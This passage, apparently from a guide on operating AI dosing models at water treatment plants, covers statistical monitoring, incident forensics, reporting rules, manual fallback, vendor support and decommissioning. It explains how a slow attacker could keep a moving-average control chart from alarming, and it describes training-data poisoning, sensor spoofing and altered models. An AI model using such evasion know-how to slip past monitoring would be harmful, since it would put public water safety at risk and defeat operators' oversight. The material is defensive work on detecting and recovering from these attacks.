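A slow attack can go unnoticed if engineers recalculate the centre of the chart every day from the last 30 results to allow for seasonal changes in the river. If an attacker lowers the residual by 0.002 a day, the 30-day average falls too and stays only about 0.03 above it, much less than the normal daily variation. After 250 days the residual is 0.5, half the target. With limits 0.3 either side of the moving centre, the chart would have raised about one alarm on average in that time, compared with 0.7 without an attack. The trend test for power grids failed against slow attacks for the same reason.

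The target residual does not change with the seasons, so the plant can fix the chart's centre at 1.0. The cumulative total then passes 0.5 on about day 47, when the residual is still 0.9. An attacker can respond by lowering the residual only to 0.95. Random variation would still set off the cumulative chart after about 38 days on average, but staff might find nothing wrong and reset it. Fixing the centre therefore limits how much harm a patient attacker can do, even if staff never discover the attack.

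An attacker can also act between tests. If the technician always takes the sample at 9 a.m., nobody will notice a very low dose that lasts from 1 to 4 a.m. Testing at a random hour each day gives a one-in-eight chance of catching it that day, or 85% within two weeks.

### Finding out what went wrong

One morning, the hand test shows a residual of 0.5. According to the log, the model requested a dose of 1.5 and the controller raised it to its lower limit of 2.0. The model may have drifted, someone may have spoofed its sensors, or someone may have altered it. Staff can investigate in this order:

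1. **Protect the water.** Operators switch to the fixed dose and disconnect the model's server from the network. They leave the server on, because restarting it would erase the evidence in its memory and might reload a clean model.
2. **Copy the evidence.** Engineers copy the memory, the model, its settings, the software that runs it and the logs from both the server and the controller.
3. **Check the sensors.** A technician measures the river water with portable instruments.
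4. **Compare the files.** On a separate, trusted computer, engineers calculate the hashes of the copied files and compare them with the signed list.
5. **Replay the logged inputs.** Engineers run the logged readings through the signed copy of the model on that computer. If it also requests 1.5, the running model behaved as the approved one would have. If it requests 2.5, something on the server changed the answer.
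6. **Decide on restoration.** The results point to a cause, and the cause determines what has to happen before the model returns.

| Portable instruments agree with sensors? | Files match signed list? | Signed copy gives the logged doses? | Most likely cause | Before the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Spoofing or a faulty sensor | Repair the sensor and secure its connection |
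| Yes | No | No | Altered model or settings | Find out how the attacker got in and rebuild the server |
| Yes | Yes | No | Altered memory or faulty hardware | Rebuild the server and test its hardware |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Drift, or poisoning before the model was signed | Check the training records and retrain |

Drift and poisoning produce the same pattern because in both cases the approved model is itself wrong. Staff can use the laboratory's notebooks to tell them apart. If the archive disagrees with the notebooks for the same days, the training data has been corrupted. If the two records agree but recent tests show a higher demand for similar readings, the river has changed.

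An attacker can mislead this investigation, for example by no longer falsifying the sensor readings when the technician arrives. If staff refrigerate a water sample each day, they can later test the water as it was during the attack. An attacker who controlled the server may have logged false inputs, so engineers should use readings recorded elsewhere if they have them. The incident may also have more than one cause.

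If staff cannot identify the cause, the model should stay off. They should verify any order to turn it back on by calling a known number. In the SANS survey on AI, one in five respondents had encountered deepfake-assisted deception aimed at site staff, and Help Net Security notes that plant staff often approve changes by phone or radio because they recognise the caller's voice.

### Who has to be told

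Most reporting rules cover attacks, so the diagnosis affects whether anyone has a duty to report. The main cross-sector rules in early December 2026 are:

| Rule | Who reports | What | Deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (United States) | Most larger companies in critical infrastructure, and some smaller ones | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | Not yet in force |
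| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of digital products | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, then a final report | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Operators of essential services, including water and energy | Significant incidents | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Applies through national laws |

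CISA sent its final rule under CIRCIA, a 2022 law, to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November (MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026)). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. Until then, companies outside the federal government can report to CISA voluntarily. Some narrower US reporting duties already apply. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists a 72-hour deadline for cleared defence contractors and a requirement that listed companies inform investors within four business days of judging an incident material. Large power companies report under a NERC standard, CIP-008.

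CIRCIA would cover an incident only if it endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", so it would not cover a model that has only drifted. The 72 hours would start when the company reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred, and a plant that never compares its sensors with portable instruments might never form that belief. Older US federal drinking-water rules depend on the physical result rather than its cause. A plant that treats surface water must tell the state by the end of the next business day if the residual entering the pipes falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre. The residual at the plant in the example is 0.5, so the plant would not have to report under that rule either.

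The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident (European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*). The notification goes to a national incident response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The deadlines run from when the manufacturer, after an initial assessment, is reasonably certain of the exploitation or incident (Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026)). The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which is how a water plant would learn that attackers had compromised the same vendor's model elsewhere.

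These duties leave gaps for AI components. A plant that trains its own model does not place a product on the market, so the Cyber Resilience Act probably requires nobody to report a flaw in that model. It is also unclear whether using a printed pattern to fool a camera counts as exploiting a vulnerability. ENISA's reporting platform does not yet accept voluntary reports of near misses, though ENISA plans to add them (Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026)). The EU's AI Act separately requires reports of serious incidents, including those caused by malfunctions rather than attacks, but most of its requirements for high-risk AI in infrastructure do not apply yet.

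### Whether staff can run the plant without the model

An investigation can take weeks, so a fallback that works only for a weekend is not enough. In Christopher (2025), *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, a SANS survey of 330 professionals, 19% of incidents took more than a month to remedy.

The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, urges US policymakers to make resilience a central aim of AI security. It cites a SANS finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd (2026), *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). The survey covered 696 practitioners. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that another 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know. In a smaller sample, every security chief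 expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the office network.

The 15% probably understates how many plants could manage without one AI component, because the question was about losing central control systems altogether. A plant that turns off its dosing model keeps its pump controllers and screens. The question's wording also affects the result. In an earlier survey of water facilities, 61% said they had tested and confirmed manual operation (Parsons (2025), *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management*), but that finding did not specify a duration. The 40% who did not know is the more worrying figure, because they could have found out by running a drill.

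Automation can also erode the skills that a fallback depends on. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of this but cite no measurements, and the best evidence comes from other professions. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

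If water treatment is similar, staff will still know how to set a pump by hand but may be worse at judging how much chlorine murky river water needs. A drill should therefore include water that is hard to treat and require staff to choose the dose themselves. A 48-hour drill covers six eight-hour shifts, so the night staff practise too.

Written instructions matter as well, since 68% of respondents in the 2026 survey said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe risk. Among organisations that tested their plans every year and had fully built OT into them, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents (Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026)). These are respondents' own estimates, and well-funded organisations may be better at both testing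 and recovery.

### Old equipment and short-lived models

Plant equipment often stays in service for decades, while the technology behind an AI component changes much faster. Each version of Python, the programming language behind much machine-learning software, gets security fixes for about five years. Hosted models can be withdrawn sooner. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and withdrew it in October 2025. At that rate, a pump controller that lasts 25 years would need about 19 hosted models, one after another. A model stored at the plant remains available, but it still needs software and a compatible chip to run.

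The Cyber Resilience Act will help with part of this problem. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties apply, manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The period should be longer if people can reasonably expect to use the product for longer (Sorena, a guide to the Act). Each security update must stay available for at least ten years or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer (Sorena). National authorities will monitor how manufacturers choose support periods, and the EU text also provides for publishing average support periods by product category.

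A controller placed on the market before that date is exempt from the support duty unless someone substantially modifies it, but the reporting duty already covers it (Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*). The support duty covers security flaws, so it would not normally require a vendor to retrain a model that has drifted.

Operators have to secure some protections by contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a switch to disable AI features, the ability to run on site, and a policy on how the vendor may use the plant's data, including whether it may train on them. The plant can also require the vendor to deposit the model's weights, settings, software and training records with a third party, which releases them if the vendor closes or ends support. The deposit is useful only if the plant can run the model from it, so staff should load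 the copy on a spare machine once a year and replay some logged inputs.

The contract should also require enough notice to replace the model. If a plant needs six months to buy a replacement and a year to compare it with the old model in every season, it needs 18 months' notice. Small utilities may lack the bargaining power to get this, in which case they should avoid giving a hosted model any task they cannot quickly return to staff.

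Operators often cannot realistically replace every component as soon as its support ends. John Strand, the owner of a security company, told The IT Nerd that many older systems cannot easily be replaced or even isolated. An unsupported dosing model may be acceptable for a while if it accepts only a few numbers, operates within firm limits and is still accurate according to the control chart. An unsupported assistant that reads outside documents is much harder to defend, because attackers can keep sending it new text.

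### Removing the component

Before removing a model, staff check what else depends on it. For instance, the maintenance predictor may use the doses it calculates as an input, and operators may rely on one of its alarms. The replacement then takes over control of the pump, and the old model keeps calculating doses in the background until the plant has been through a flood.

When the old model is no longer needed, engineers delete its account, its permission to set the dose, its network paths and the vendor's remote access. They also take it off the list of approved files so that an attacker cannot reload a version that nobody monitors. They should keep one offline copy of the model and its logs for later investigations. Staff then erase the model and its data from the server before disposing of the hardware. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model can retain information from the operational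 data used to train it, so a vendor's promise to delete those data should also cover any models trained on them. The plant will rarely be able to verify the deletion.

Finally, engineers repeat the hazard analysis. Suppose the plant returns to manual dosing, and staff make a dangerous overdose twice a year. To meet the plant's target of one harmful overdose in 1,000 years, the interlock's chance of failure can be no more than

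0.001 ÷ 2 = 0.0005

This requires SIL 3, but the plant bought a SIL 2 interlock, assuming the model would be in control. That interlock has a 0.002 chance of failing, so it would allow a harmful overdose about once in 250 years. The plant therefore needs a better interlock or another safeguard before it removes the model, and it should make the same calculation for any long period when it runs on its fallback.
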